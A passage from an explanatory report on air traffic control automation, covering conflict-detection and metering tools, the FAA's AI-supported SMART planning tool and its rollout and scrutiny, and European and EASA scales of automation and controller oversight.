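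Willems and colleagues studied how false alerts affect controllers. Eight controllers each worked simulated traffic alone in a sector based on Indianapolis. The researchers compared the older probe with one that started each trajectory from the latest tracked position, widened the box further into the future and recalculated the paths before giving an alert. They also varied whether alerts appeared on the main radar screen or only on the associate's screen.

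The controllers used the probe only when its alerts appeared on the main screen. Alerts there more than halved the average time they took to correct a poor altitude instruction. They reported fewer nuisance alerts with the improved software, but the display had also changed, so the experiment cannot show how much of this came from better predictions. The older software showed red, yellow and muted alerts on the main screen, while the improved software showed no yellow ones. Observers judged that controllers with alerts on the main screen were less aware of the traffic, because they reacted to the alerts instead of finding conflicts themselves.

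A setup error further reduced the study's value. The researchers meant to vary how often the alerts were right, to find the lowest reliability controllers would accept, but the settings stayed the same in every run. They based their analysis on 6 of each controller's 12 runs. Even so, the controllers accepted alerts less reliable than those of the system then in service. The FAA finished improving ERAM's conflict probe and trajectory model in 2024, according to its *2024 NextGen Annual Report* (2024).

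### Europe's planning tools

Europe has no single counterpart to ERAM because each national provider chooses its own system. France has been introducing Thales's 4-Flight, and Germany has been introducing Indra's iCAS. The planning functions are similar, however, and are generally called medium-term conflict detection.

SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025) describes tools that show potential conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Like the US tools, they predict trajectories and compare them. They can also show pairs of aircraft that will stay safely apart but restrict each other's manoeuvres. For example, an aircraft directly below another cannot climb when its crew ask for a better level.

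The alerts go mainly to the planning controller, who agrees the heights and routes at which aircraft enter and leave the sector. The planner can leave an alert alone if the conflict is likely to disappear. Otherwise, the planner can change those heights or routes, or hand the problem to the tactical controller, who talks to the aircraft. Agreeing a change with the previous sector removes the conflict before the tactical controller has to deal with it, which saves some of the work that uses up a sector's capacity.

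Some centres add a tactical controller tool, which looks up to 5 to 8 minutes ahead and can check whether an aircraft's current clearance will cause a loss of separation, giving the controller time to correct it. Britain's version, iFACTS, entered service at the Swanwick centre in 2011 and can show an aircraft's path up to 18 minutes ahead. It warns the controller if an aircraft deviates from its clearance, and shows possible conflicts before the controller assigns a new altitude.

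European engineers faced the same uncertainty as those who built ERAM. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007) describes an early European tool that put a buffer zone around each predicted path and refined the prediction as it tracked the aircraft. EUROCONTROL wrote the operational requirements in 1998 and ran simulations in 1999 and 2000, but field trials showed that the tool needed further refinement. A programme to help centres introduce such tools ran from 2005 to 2012.

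### Putting arrivals in order

Conflict tools deal with pairs of aircraft, but near a busy airport the difficulty is that many aircraft need to use the same runway at about the same time.

Suppose airlines schedule 40 arrivals evenly over an hour at an airport that can accept 30. An aircraft arrives every 1.5 minutes, but the airport can accept one only every 2 minutes. The first aircraft lands on time, and each later one waits half a minute longer than the one before it. The last is scheduled to land at minute 58.5 but lands at minute 78, a delay of 19.5 minutes. The delays average 9.75 minutes and total 390 minutes.

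Scheduling software cannot remove this delay, because there are too few landing slots, but it can help traffic managers move the waiting to where it costs least and avoid wasting slots. The delay also depends on a forecast of the landing rate, and a small error in that forecast can change the delay substantially. If the airport can actually accept 32 aircraft an hour, the last one waits 14.6 minutes, but if it can accept only 28, the last one waits about 25 minutes.

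The older way to control such a flow is to keep a fixed distance, say 20 miles, between aircraft heading for the same airport. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't adjust for gaps in other streams. Aircraft from the west may slow down to keep their spacing while landing slots go unused because few aircraft are coming from the east.

Time-based metering assigns each aircraft a time to reach a set point near the airport. The FAA's tool, Time Based Flow Management (TBFM), predicts when each flight will get there, puts the flights in order and assigns times that leave the required gaps. As a flight comes closer, the software freezes its time so that the plan does not keep changing. The controller sees how much delay the aircraft needs and decides how to create it, for example by slowing the aircraft or turning it off the direct route.

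Slowing down saves fuel compared with circling near the airport, but it can absorb only a short delay. An aircraft that slows from 480 to 456 knots over 480 miles arrives just over 3 minutes later. The last flight in the example needs a delay more than six times as long, so part of it would have to come from a longer route, a holding pattern or a later take-off.

Short flights are especially hard to fit in. By the time an aircraft is ready to leave an airport half an hour away, flights from further off may already have taken the available times. TBFM lets the tower find a gap in the stream and plan the take-off to match, but the aircraft can miss the gap if it leaves late, for example after a slow taxi to the runway. TBFM runs at all 20 en route centres and serves most of the major airports below them. In 2024 the FAA was planning to renew the system's hardware and software over the next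 five years.

European airports use an arrival manager, AMAN, which does much the same work. Early versions usually dealt with aircraft in the last 100 to 120 miles of flight, too late for a large change in speed. Extended versions reach 180 miles or more. Because many European countries are small, this often means asking another country's controllers to slow aircraft bound for an airport they do not serve. Heathrow began such a scheme in 2014, and when delays build up, controllers in neighbouring countries can slow its arrivals up to 350 miles from London. The scheme depends on agreements between air traffic providers as well as on software, because the neighbouring controllers take on extra work while the airlines save the fuel.

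### Scheduling the airport surface

Aircraft also queue to take off. If ten aircraft reach a runway together and one can leave every two minutes, the last waits 18 minutes with its engines running. Surface metering moves most of this wait to the gate, where the engines can stay off.

The FAA schedules departures with the Terminal Flight Data Manager (TFDM). Airlines report when each flight will be ready. The software estimates the taxi time, assigns a place in the runway queue and works back to the time when the aircraft should leave its gate. A short queue has to remain, because otherwise one late aircraft would leave the runway idle. A flight held at its gate can block the next arrival, so the airline and the tower have to share their plans.

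TFDM also gives tower controllers electronic strips for recording flight details, replacing paper ones. Some airports get only the electronic strips at first, while others also get the scheduling tools. In fiscal year 2025, Charlotte became the first airport to get formal approval for the full version. San Francisco, Oakland and Seattle started using TFDM the same year, according to the FAA's final NextGen report. In 2024, the FAA planned to equip 49 airports by 2029, down from an original 89, amid wider delays to NextGen.

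The European equivalent combines a departure manager with a set of data-sharing procedures called Airport Collaborative Decision Making. The airline or its ground handler gives a target time for the aircraft to be ready to leave the stand. The software uses this target, the expected taxi time and the runway queue to calculate when the crew should receive approval to start their engines. The airport sends the resulting take-off time to EUROCONTROL's Network Manager. This improves estimates of when the flight will reach sectors hundreds of miles away, which matters because an aircraft still at its gate has no track for a trajectory predictor to use.

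### Balancing demand across the network

Flow management works on the longest time scale, often several hours ahead. The FAA's main tool is the Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS), which predicts trajectories for flights across the country and counts how many will enter each sector and reach each airport in each period. When a count is too high, traffic managers can reroute flights, require a set spacing between them, temporarily stop departures or delay flights on the ground.

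In a ground delay programme, the software gives each flight a landing slot and subtracts the flying time to get a new departure time. If all 40 flights in the earlier example were still at their gates, the last could take off 19.5 minutes late and fly straight to the runway. In practice, some flights are already in the air and cannot wait on the ground. If 10 of the 40 are airborne and land almost on time, the other 30 share nearly all of the 390 minutes of delay, or about 13 minutes each.

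A ground delay burns less fuel than holding in the air, but traffic managers have to order it before they know how the weather will develop. A three-hour flight needs its new departure time more than three hours before it lands. If fog clears early, the airport can accept more aircraft, but those still at distant gates cannot arrive in time to use the slots. If the fog lasts longer than forecast, aircraft that have already left must hold in the air. Traffic managers often accept some holding in the air so that a few flights are close enough to fill open slots.

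Airlines take part in these decisions because they know which flights carry connecting passengers or crews near the end of their permitted hours. They can exchange slots among their own flights. Another function, the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program, lets an airline list several acceptable routes and state how much delay it would accept to avoid the longer ones. The software then picks a route from this list according to the space available.

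In Europe, the Network Manager schedules traffic with the Enhanced Tactical Flow Management System (ETFMS). National centres set the capacity of their sectors, and the Network Manager calculates take-off times that keep traffic within those limits. As a basic rule, it takes flights in the order they would have reached the crowded sector. A flight must normally take off between 5 minutes before and 10 minutes after its calculated time. If it crosses several restricted sectors, the longest delay applies.

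That 15-minute window is wide by the standards of the other tools. Two aircraft with assigned take-off times 10 minutes apart can take off at the same time and both comply. Flow management can keep the number of aircraft in a sector roughly within its limit, but it cannot keep particular aircraft apart, so controllers still need the conflict tools when the traffic arrives.

TFMS is near the end of its working life. In 2024, the FAA planned to replace it fully in 2031 with Flow Management Data and Services, which has a more modern design. SMART, the AI-supported planning tool the FAA has used since September 2026, also handles flow planning. The next section covers SMART and its data platform.

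### Where machine learning improves the predictions

The conflict equations are exact, so machine learning has little to add to them. It helps more with their inputs, especially those that depend on habits that flight plans don't record. For example, controllers often let aircraft skip part of the planned route when a sector is quiet. A predictor that follows the plan will then put the flight in the wrong place, and perhaps in the wrong sector. A model fitted to past flights can use the destination, the time of day and whether the military is using nearby airspace to estimate which flights will get a shortcut.

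EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, uses machine learning to forecast the routes aircraft will actually fly. The forecasts give better counts of the aircraft expected in each sector, which help supervisors decide how many sectors to open. NASA has worked with airlines at Dallas on machine-learning forecasts of taxi times and runway delays, so that airlines can see when a different departure route would let a flight take off sooner. Taxi time suits machine learning because it is easy to measure afterwards but depends on the gate, the runway, the queue and the weather in ways that are hard to write down as rules.

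Both uses concern planning, where a bad forecast mostly causes delays. Keeping aircraft apart is more demanding. A model can have a smaller average error than the old software and still do worse in the unusual cases that lead to conflicts, because its training data contains few of them. It can also become outdated when a country closes its airspace or a provider redraws its routes. Advising on how to resolve a conflict goes a step beyond predicting it. Researchers have tested such advice with controllers, as a later section describes.

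The forecast that Europe will require new aircraft to send would provide some of the missing information more directly. It would show the planned descent, which ERAM predicted poorly in the Denver simulation. But the aircraft cannot forecast the controller's next shortcut, so a model of controllers' habits would still be useful.

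## SMART, the FAA's AI-supported planning tool

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which forecasts where traffic will exceed the capacity of a sector or airport and recommends new routes and times. Like TFMS, SMART is used for flow management, but it starts earlier and draws on more kinds of data. On 10 November the agency announced it was extending the tool from the Washington area to all 22 en route centres, 20 in the contiguous United States and two outside it.

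### SMART and its data platform

The FAA bought SMART together with Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), the planned replacement for TFMS. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the purchase, describes the problem as weather and airport capacity data sitting in separate systems, with staff often having to work from numerous screens and spreadsheets. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said in May that no FAA facility had the whole national picture in one place, according to Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

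FMDS combines flight plans, airline schedules and live position reports to estimate current and future traffic and predict where capacity will fall short. Managers at the national command center will use it to adjust schedules and routes, including local reroutes around storms, and to exchange live data with airlines. SMART, an addition to FMDS, coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside existing systems. The agency can therefore use SMART before FMDS has fully replaced TFMS.

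The FAA has published little about the AI itself. According to the fact sheet, AI analyses schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict traffic flows, but neither document specifies the type of model or gives an error rate. AIN (2026) reports that Bedford spoke in May of using AI and machine learning to manage traffic flow.

The supplier, Air Space Intelligence (ASI), already sells software to airlines. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) uses Alaska Airlines, which operates roughly 1,500 flights on a typical day, to show how SMART might work. The FAA's task is harder in one respect, because it has to share limited airspace among competing airlines, while an airline's dispatchers plan only their own flights. The fact sheet says that the FAA, airlines and other operators will agree on routes and departure times, but it gives no rule for who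 gives way when two airlines want the same slot.

### How a recommendation reaches a flight

*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Staffing matters because a centre can split a busy sector only if it has a second team. If the data wrongly show that team on duty, a planner could send about six too many aircraft to the typical sector in Welch and colleagues' workload model.

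Take an imaginary evening flight from Dulles to Atlanta. SMART forecasts that storms will push other traffic into a sector on its route and that demand there will exceed capacity. The recommendation then passes through three groups of people:

1. FAA specialists at the SMART center in Washington review the data and recommend a route further west.
2. The Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, receives the recommendation and passes it to the facilities responsible for the airspace.
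3. Managers at those facilities decide whether to act on it.

If the managers accept, the flight can leave on the new route. If they decline, it keeps the old route, and they can still use the usual measures, such as holding it at the gate. The time these reviews take matters little for a forecast made days ahead, but a storm can move while people are considering a recommendation made an hour or two before departure.

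### Planning traffic and keeping aircraft apart

In the FAA's announcements about SMART, a "conflict" means that two or more flights need the same limited capacity, not that two aircraft will come too close. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) describes SMART's users as traffic managers, and controllers remain responsible for separation.

| Tool | What it predicts | How far ahead | Who acts on it |
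|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Too much traffic for a sector or airport | Hours to months | Managers at local facilities |
| ERAM's conflict probe | Two aircraft coming too close | 3 to 20 minutes | Sector controllers |
| Conflict Alert | Two aircraft about to come too close | Up to 2.5 minutes en route | The controller talking to the aircraft |

Even if the FAA wanted SMART to do the controllers' task, its forecasts would be too imprecise to keep aircraft separated. A 10-knot error in predicted speed makes an aircraft's predicted position wrong by 20 nautical miles after two hours, four times the usual en route separation. The same forecast can still be good enough for planning, because an aircraft at 480 knots covers 20 miles in two and a half minutes, which hardly changes a count of the aircraft in a sector over 15 minutes.

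E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* reports that one participant in the project said it did not focus on "safety critical functions". That accurately describes what the software does, but a bad plan can still affect safety indirectly by giving a controller too much traffic. Controllers and traffic managers can slow, hold or divert aircraft in response, though this adds work for a team that is already busy.

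A good plan has the opposite effect. Suppose SMART helps managers move four aircraft from a sector with 16 to an identical one with 8, so that each has 12. In the workload model, the share of time the busier team spends on tasks falls from about 80% to 55%, while the other team's share rises from about 35% to 55%. The fall is larger than the rise because conflict work grows faster than traffic.

### Two hours or six months ahead

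Reports from 2026 differ widely on how far ahead SMART looks. Travel Tomorrow gives two hours, citing remarks by Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy on 17 April. On 21 April, Frank Matus of Thales, one of the companies then competing for the work, described a range "between six months and up to hours before operation", according to FLYING's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026). Futurism reports that Duffy also told CBS the software could find conflicts 45 days ahead, and in June the FAA promised forecasts "days, weeks, and even months in advance".

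These figures are compatible if SMART supports several kinds of planning. Months ahead, planners know the airlines' schedules and each airport's usual capacity, so they can spot an hour like the one in the earlier example, with 40 scheduled arrivals at an airport that can accept 30. On the day, the flights in such an hour can only queue, because they can rarely leave before their advertised times.

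An airline planning weeks ahead can also move a flight earlier. If the airport has about ten minutes of free capacity on each side of the busy hour, the airlines can remove the queue by moving some flights earlier and others later. No flight has to move more than 9.75 minutes, and the average move is 5 minutes. These figures fit Duffy's description to CBS of moving flights by 5 to 10 minutes. Moving flights this way does not work at an airport that is full all day, because there are no free slots.

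Planning around individual storms requires a much shorter horizon. Six months ahead, a forecaster can estimate how often thunderstorms will disrupt Washington in June, but not which sector a storm will block on a given afternoon. Two hours ahead, the storm may be visible on radar, airlines have filed many of the flight plans, and some of the aircraft are already in the air. Planners therefore do most rerouting around weather in the last few hours, and make most schedule changes weeks or months ahead.

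The FAA's published results are about reroutes. The agency announced them when SMART had been in use for seven weeks, which was too early to check any six-month forecast made since the launch. The first of those forecasts can be checked in March 2027.

### The contract and the launch

The Air Current reported that by April 2026 Palantir, Thales and ASI were competing to supply SMART, a project that Bedford led personally. The FAA chose ASI on 22 June. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years (Pope, 2026, *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system*), or about $73 million a year. It covers both FMDS and SMART (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software*).

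Officials planned to start with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to FLYING's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. The launch on 21 September was limited to flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. It came 13 weeks after the contract award, although development had begun by April. Analysts quoted by PhocusWire had cautioned that the FAA might be too optimistic about how soon it could put both systems fully into service.

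### What the 180 reroutes show

According to Pope, the FAA said in its 10 November announcement that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is a total of 30 hours and just under 14,400 gallons. Over the 51 days from launch through the announcement, the daily average was about 3.5 flights, 35 minutes and 280 gallons.

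The FAA's two averages imply a saving of 8 gallons a minute, which is plausible for a mix of aircraft, or of time saved in the air and on the ground. A single-aisle airliner burns roughly 13 gallons a minute in cruise, a small regional jet burns less, and an aircraft waiting on a taxiway burns far less.

Neither Pope nor Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports what the FAA compared the flights with to calculate the savings. If the agency used SMART's forecast of the delay on the original route, any error in the forecast would carry over to the saving. Suppose SMART predicts a 25-minute delay on the original route, and managers choose another that adds 15 minutes of flying. The apparent saving is 10 minutes. If the delay would really have been only 12 minutes, the reroute made the flight 3 minutes later than it would have been on the original route.

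Traffic managers and airlines already rerouted flights before SMART, so they would probably have found some of the 180 routes without it. A reroute that helps one flight can also delay others by adding traffic to the sectors it enters, much as Jacksonville's new sector overloaded its neighbours.

Comparing average delays around Washington before and after the launch would not show whether SMART had this effect. The three airports handle more than 1,000 flights a day, and 35 minutes spread over just 1,000 flights is about 2 seconds per flight, a difference that a single thunderstorm would hide.

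A better test would randomly split the flights for which SMART had found a new route into two equal groups. The specialists would send the recommendations for one group to the command center and withhold the rest, so managers would handle the other group as before. The FAA would compare the actual delay, flying time and fuel of the two groups, including flights whose managers declined the recommendation. Because the split is random, storms and busy days would affect both groups about equally. The FAA would also have to measure delays to other flights in the same sectors, perhaps by switching the recommendations on and off for whole blocks of time.

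Such a test would not need to be large. If the total time of similar flights typically varies by about 20 minutes either way, a trial with 90 flights in each group would measure the average saving to within about 6 minutes. That could tell a 10-minute saving from none, and the FAA had enough flights for such a trial in the first seven weeks. Measuring the effect on neighbouring traffic would take longer.

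The value of the contract depends on how much the savings grow. If each minute saved is worth $100 to an airline, including fuel (an assumed round figure), a 10-minute saving is worth $1,000. Covering $73 million a year would take about 73,000 such reroutes, or 200 a day across the country. That is about 9 a day for each centre, compared with 3.5 a day in the Washington area so far. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SMART, because the same money also pays for FMDS and a limited launch will produce fewer reroutes than full use.

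### Airlines, controllers and critics

Airlines have publicly supported the project. In the FAA's June announcement, Chris Sununu, head of the trade association Airlines for America, called it "an encouraging step forward" and said airlines were working with the agency to make sure it provided more efficient routes and more predictable information about capacity. Airlines have an interest in both, but if one is asked to move a flight by ten minutes, its passengers may miss their connections while a competitor gains the free slot.

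Bedford said in the same announcement that the new systems would reduce controllers' workload. The announcement quotes the airlines' association and ASI's chief executive, but nobody from the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. The savings announced in November are in minutes and gallons, so they do not show whether the systems reduce workload.

Critics say SMART will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control, according to *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). Better planning can make fuller use of existing runways and controllers, but it cannot add more. *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) reports that the launch came amid growing public anxiety about AI. The FAA has stressed that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft.

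### The lawmakers' letter

On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked Duffy and Bedford to pause SMART in the Washington area until the FAA had answered their questions about it. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and asked for a reply by 19 October. Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* sets out most of the questions:

- **Approval:** Did the FAA make a formal in-service decision, its approval to put a system into operation, before the launch? Did it complete a signed Safety Risk Management Document, which records the hazards of a change and how the agency will control them? Did it waive or shorten any steps to meet the launch date?
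- **Models:** Which models does SMART use, and how did the FAA validate their accuracy? How do they perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage?
- **People:** What training did staff receive, and how did the FAA consult airports, airlines and the controllers' union?
- **Overrides:** Once a facility's leaders have accepted a recommendation, can a controller or traffic management specialist still override it? How does the FAA record and evaluate such decisions?

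The FAA's description of human control does not fully address overrides. Local managers can decline a recommendation, but the people who handle the traffic may know something the managers do not, such as that a sector is already close to its limit. The right to decline is also of little use to managers who lack the training or information to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Airways found no public information on what SMART training local decision-makers had completed or what criteria they used.

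The FAA reportedly replied on 13 October in an email to The Washington Sun, saying that it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the programme. It also described the route from the specialists through the command center to local leaders. Testing and training therefore continued after the launch, but the reply does not show how much of either the FAA had finished beforehand.

According to Ryan, the lawmakers also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before the FAA used it nationwide. The FAA did not address their questions about testing and training when it announced the nationwide extension on 10 November. If the evaluation began at launch, it is due to end on 20 December, 40 days after that announcement.

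## How work is divided between controllers and machines

SMART recommends routes, and people make every decision. European planners intend to automate more. Under the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), software would eventually find conflicts, choose solutions and send the instructions in some phases of flight, and a controller would step in only when a situation fell outside the software's limits. The plan moves toward this through five levels of automation, numbered 0 to 4.

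### The Master Plan's levels

The plan divides control into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software helps gather and analyse information at every level of automation, so the levels differ mainly in who chooses the action and who carries it out.

| Level | What the software does | What the controller does | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: low automation | Gathers and analyses information | Makes all decisions and carries them out | 2030 |
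| 1: decision support | Offers options | Chooses an action and carries it out | None of its own |
| 2: resolution support | Proposes the best solution and carries out what the controller approves | Approves the solution or replaces it | 2035 |
| 3: conditional automation | Chooses a solution and carries it out | Supervises and can override | None of its own |
| 4: confined automation | Makes and carries out all decisions within set limits | Steps in when the software asks | 2045, for certain phases of flight |

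The 2030 target requires little change, because European centres already use level 0 tools widely. The main addition should be more machine learning in flow management, air traffic control and airport processes. The next target requires much more change, with a rise of two levels in five years. According to the plan, controllers in 2025 got limited help from conflict tools and gave most clearances by voice, and pilots could not load data link clearances directly into their avionics. At level 2, the software has to send the approved clearance itself. The controller has to use the radio for any aircraft that cannot receive clearances that way, and Europe's coming equipment rule covers only new aircraft.

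To reach level 2, providers need better trajectory prediction, tools that direct a controller's attention to a developing problem, and automatic speech recognition. Speech recognition could capture the turn instructions that controllers give by voice but do not record, which are a weak point of ERAM's conflict probe. Level 4 depends on a new generation of control systems that is still in development.

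The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* adds conditions. Controllers should help design the new systems from an early stage and test them, both separately and connected to other systems. They should be able to interpret what the AI does, and gain and keep the skills to work with it. Providers should watch for early signs that a system's performance is declining. None of these conditions has a measurable threshold, so two centres could reach different conclusions about whether they were ready for the next level.

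The 2020 edition of the plan used a longer scale, which the SESAR Joint Undertaking modelled on an existing five-level scale. Level 5, the highest, was full automation with no human operator. The 2025 scale stops at level 4, where a person is still available. The final date has also been moved back from 2040 to 2045.

### One conflict at each level

In the earlier example, aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north at the same height. In 7.25 minutes they will pass 2.8 nautical miles apart, which is less than the 5-mile minimum. Turning A right by 5 degrees would increase the distance to 6.4 miles, and slowing A from 480 to 450 knots would increase it to 5.5. B could also climb 1,000 feet. But A's crew might have just told the controller by radio about a storm to their right that the software has no record of.

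| Level | Who detects the conflict | Who chooses the solution | Who sends the instruction | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software and controller | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| 1 | Software | Controller, from the software's options | Controller | Controller |
| 2 | Software | Controller, who approves or replaces the software's proposal | Software | Controller, with the software's help |
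| 3 | Software | Software, unless the controller overrides it | Software | Controller, as supervisor |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Software, which alerts the controller if it reaches its limits |

At level 0 the controller works out a solution, remembers the storm and slows A down. At level 1 the software lists all three solutions and the controller rules out the turn. At level 2 the software proposes the turn and the controller replaces it with the speed change, which the software sends. At level 3 the software chooses the turn and sends it unless the controller steps in. At level 4 the software sends the turn without showing it to the controller, so the first people who can object are A's crew, who can refuse to fly into the storm.

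The largest change comes between levels 2 and 3, because it reverses what happens when the controller is distracted. At level 2, no instruction goes out and the conflict remains, although a short-term alert should still give a late warning. At level 3, the software sends its own solution, which usually resolves the conflict but is occasionally a bad one that an attentive controller would have stopped. The safer level depends on how often the software is wrong and how often the controller is distracted.

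### Which tasks need AI

According to the Master Plan, high levels of automation are possible without AI for simple tasks and situations, but more complex ones will probably need it. Handing a flight to the next sector is a simple task because engineers can write the rule in full. If the aircraft is near the boundary and has no predicted conflict, and the next sector has accepted it, the software sends the crew the new frequency.

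Resolving several conflicts at once is harder because software has to rank many possible solutions as a good controller would. If each aircraft can turn left, turn right, climb, descend, slow down or carry on, two aircraft have 36 combinations and six have 46,656. Conventional software can search that many quickly, but ranking them means taking account of storms, pilots' requests and how busy the next sector is, and nobody has written down all of controllers' preferences. A machine-learning model could estimate those preferences from controllers' past decisions.

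The workload model from the first section shows why planners want to automate complex tasks as well as routine ones. One controller can handle about 16 aircraft in a typical sector. If software did all the routine work of bringing flights into the sector, the limit would rise to 19 or 20. If it did all the conflict work instead, the limit would rise to about 36. Both figures assume that supervising the software takes no time, so the real gains would be smaller.

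The plan's claim about AI is an expectation, and the boundary between simple and complex tasks may move. In its picture of 2045, machine learning works alongside conventional algorithms to predict trajectories, and symbolic AI, which reasons from written rules, supports complex decisions. A complex task may therefore need AI but not software that learned its behaviour from data.

### How EASA's levels compare

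EASA, the European safety regulator, has a separate scale for AI. The version in its March 2024 concept paper has six levels, based on what the AI does and how much authority its user keeps. Authority here means the ability of the user or the AI to make decisions without the other's approval. The Master Plan matches five of the six levels to its own.

| EASA level | What the AI does | User's authority | Master Plan level |
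|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | 0 |
| 1B: human assistance | Helps the user make a decision | Full | 1 |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | 2 |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | 3 |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, and the user can step in after an alert | Limited | 4 |
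| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | No match |

Both scales divide work into the same four kinds, which EASA takes from a paper by Parasuraman and colleagues (2000). But EASA's 2024 scale covers only systems that contain machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules of ERAM's conflict probe by hand, so it would have no EASA level, though it would be at level 0 in the Master Plan.

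Level 2A is also broader than the Master Plan's level 2, where the controller approves each solution before the software acts. In one of EASA's examples of level 2A, the AI decides to continue an automatic landing without the pilot's prior approval, though the pilot can overrule it. Level 2B is more demanding than the Master Plan's level 3 because the AI and its user must share an understanding of the situation and be able to redistribute tasks as they work. At the Master Plan's level 3, the controller can simply decide which aircraft the software will guide.

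The scales also differ in that a Master Plan level can change during the day, while EASA classifies a system by the most it can do. If a centre runs a sector at level 4 overnight and returns to level 2 when afternoon storms arrive, its system would stay at EASA level 3A throughout. EASA's approach makes sense for a regulator, which has to judge the system before anyone uses it.

EASA has since revised its scale. EASA (2026), a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, lists four broad levels numbered 0 to 3. The new level 0 is for AI that analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision. The Master Plan's level 0 differs because it includes information that software prepares for a controller. A machine-learning tool that showed conflicts on a controller's screen would be level 0 in the Master Plan but level 1 on EASA's scale.

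The 2024 guidance stops at level 2, short of what Europe plans for 2045. EASA (2026) published draft guidance on level 3 in June and took comments until 12 August. A later section covers the evidence EASA expects at each level.

### The American position

US Transportation Secretary Duffy called AI a tool and said "we do not replace humans in how we manage the airspace" (CBS News, *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*). Asked about AI taking over a controller's job, he answered "hell no". He also argued that controllers need more tools because people make mistakes.

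Neither SMART nor the wider American programme appears to use a public automation scale like the Master Plan's. The FAA's concept for air taxis grades automation by how closely a person is involved, but it deals with pilots and aircraft. SMART would be closest to level 1B on EASA's scale, since it recommends a route and people decide whether to use it.

The FAA could move far up the European scale and still keep Duffy's promise not to replace controllers. A controller remains at the desk at every level up to 3, although software chooses and sends the instructions at level 3. A published scale would make it easier to see how many of a controller's tasks had passed to software.

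### Workload and staffing

Supporters of automation argue that it can reduce controllers' workload. Companies involved in SMART told POLITICO that the project aims to ease the burden on controllers, according to E&E News. FAA leaders say the tool will do this by reducing congestion before it reaches controllers. The Master Plan makes the same argument for the longer term, with software handling routine tasks while people concentrate on difficult ones.

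The FAA is also thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, and many controllers work mandatory overtime, Rose reports. Dave Riley, a retired controller who spoke to Rose, expects SMART to be another useful tool but doubts it will do much about the shortage. Bedford's answer is to hire thousands more people, according to NPR's *'We can do better,' FAA head says of work to update U.S. analog air traffic system* (2026). But GAO noted in January that hiring and certification had not kept pace with the growth of air travel.

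Automation can make a shift less tiring, but up to level 3 each sector still needs a person. To save staff, a provider has to give each controller more airspace. The Master Plan expects controllers to cover wider areas, with licences based on their ability to operate the system rather than their knowledge of specific sectors. A provider could then move controllers to wherever it was short of staff. But this flexibility could weaken the human check, because a controller who knows a sector well is more likely to notice that a proposed solution won't work there.

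Controllers also have to leave their normal work to test the tools and train on them, which strains an agency that already relies on overtime. But if controllers are left out, designers learn about practical problems late. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the American controllers' union, told Rose that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and could not yet judge its effect on the workforce. In Europe, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Executive Summary* of the Master Plan describes involving the whole workforce as a condition of success.

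### Trust and skill

EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little. At level 2, a controller who re-solves every conflict before approving the software's solution saves almost no time, while one who approves everything saves a lot of time but no longer provides a check. The case for level 2 depends on controllers being able to check a solution with less effort than finding it, which they often can. For example, it is easier to confirm that one turn keeps two aircraft 6 miles apart than to find the turn.

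Controllers find it harder to keep checking solutions as the software improves. If a controller approves 50 solutions a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, a bad one comes up about every 20 shifts. If the error rate falls to one in 100,000, a bad one comes up about every 2,000 shifts, or once in about ten years of work. This is a large gain in safety, but the controller is also much less likely to be looking for errors.

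Controllers also learn to resolve conflicts through practice, which they would get less of at level 3. Those who joined after its introduction might never have resolved conflicts regularly. The Master Plan promises training that will help controllers keep their skills, and a provider could schedule simulator time or occasionally run sectors at a lower level of automation. Both measures would use up some of the time that automation saves.

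### Taking over in time

At level 4 the controller rarely acts but must be ready to. This may be manageable for a single conflict. With 7.25 minutes left, a right turn of about 3 degrees keeps aircraft A 5 miles from B. With two minutes left it takes about 11 degrees, and with one minute left about 23, ignoring the time the aircraft needs to turn. Even the 23-degree turn is possible if the controller understands the situation almost at once.

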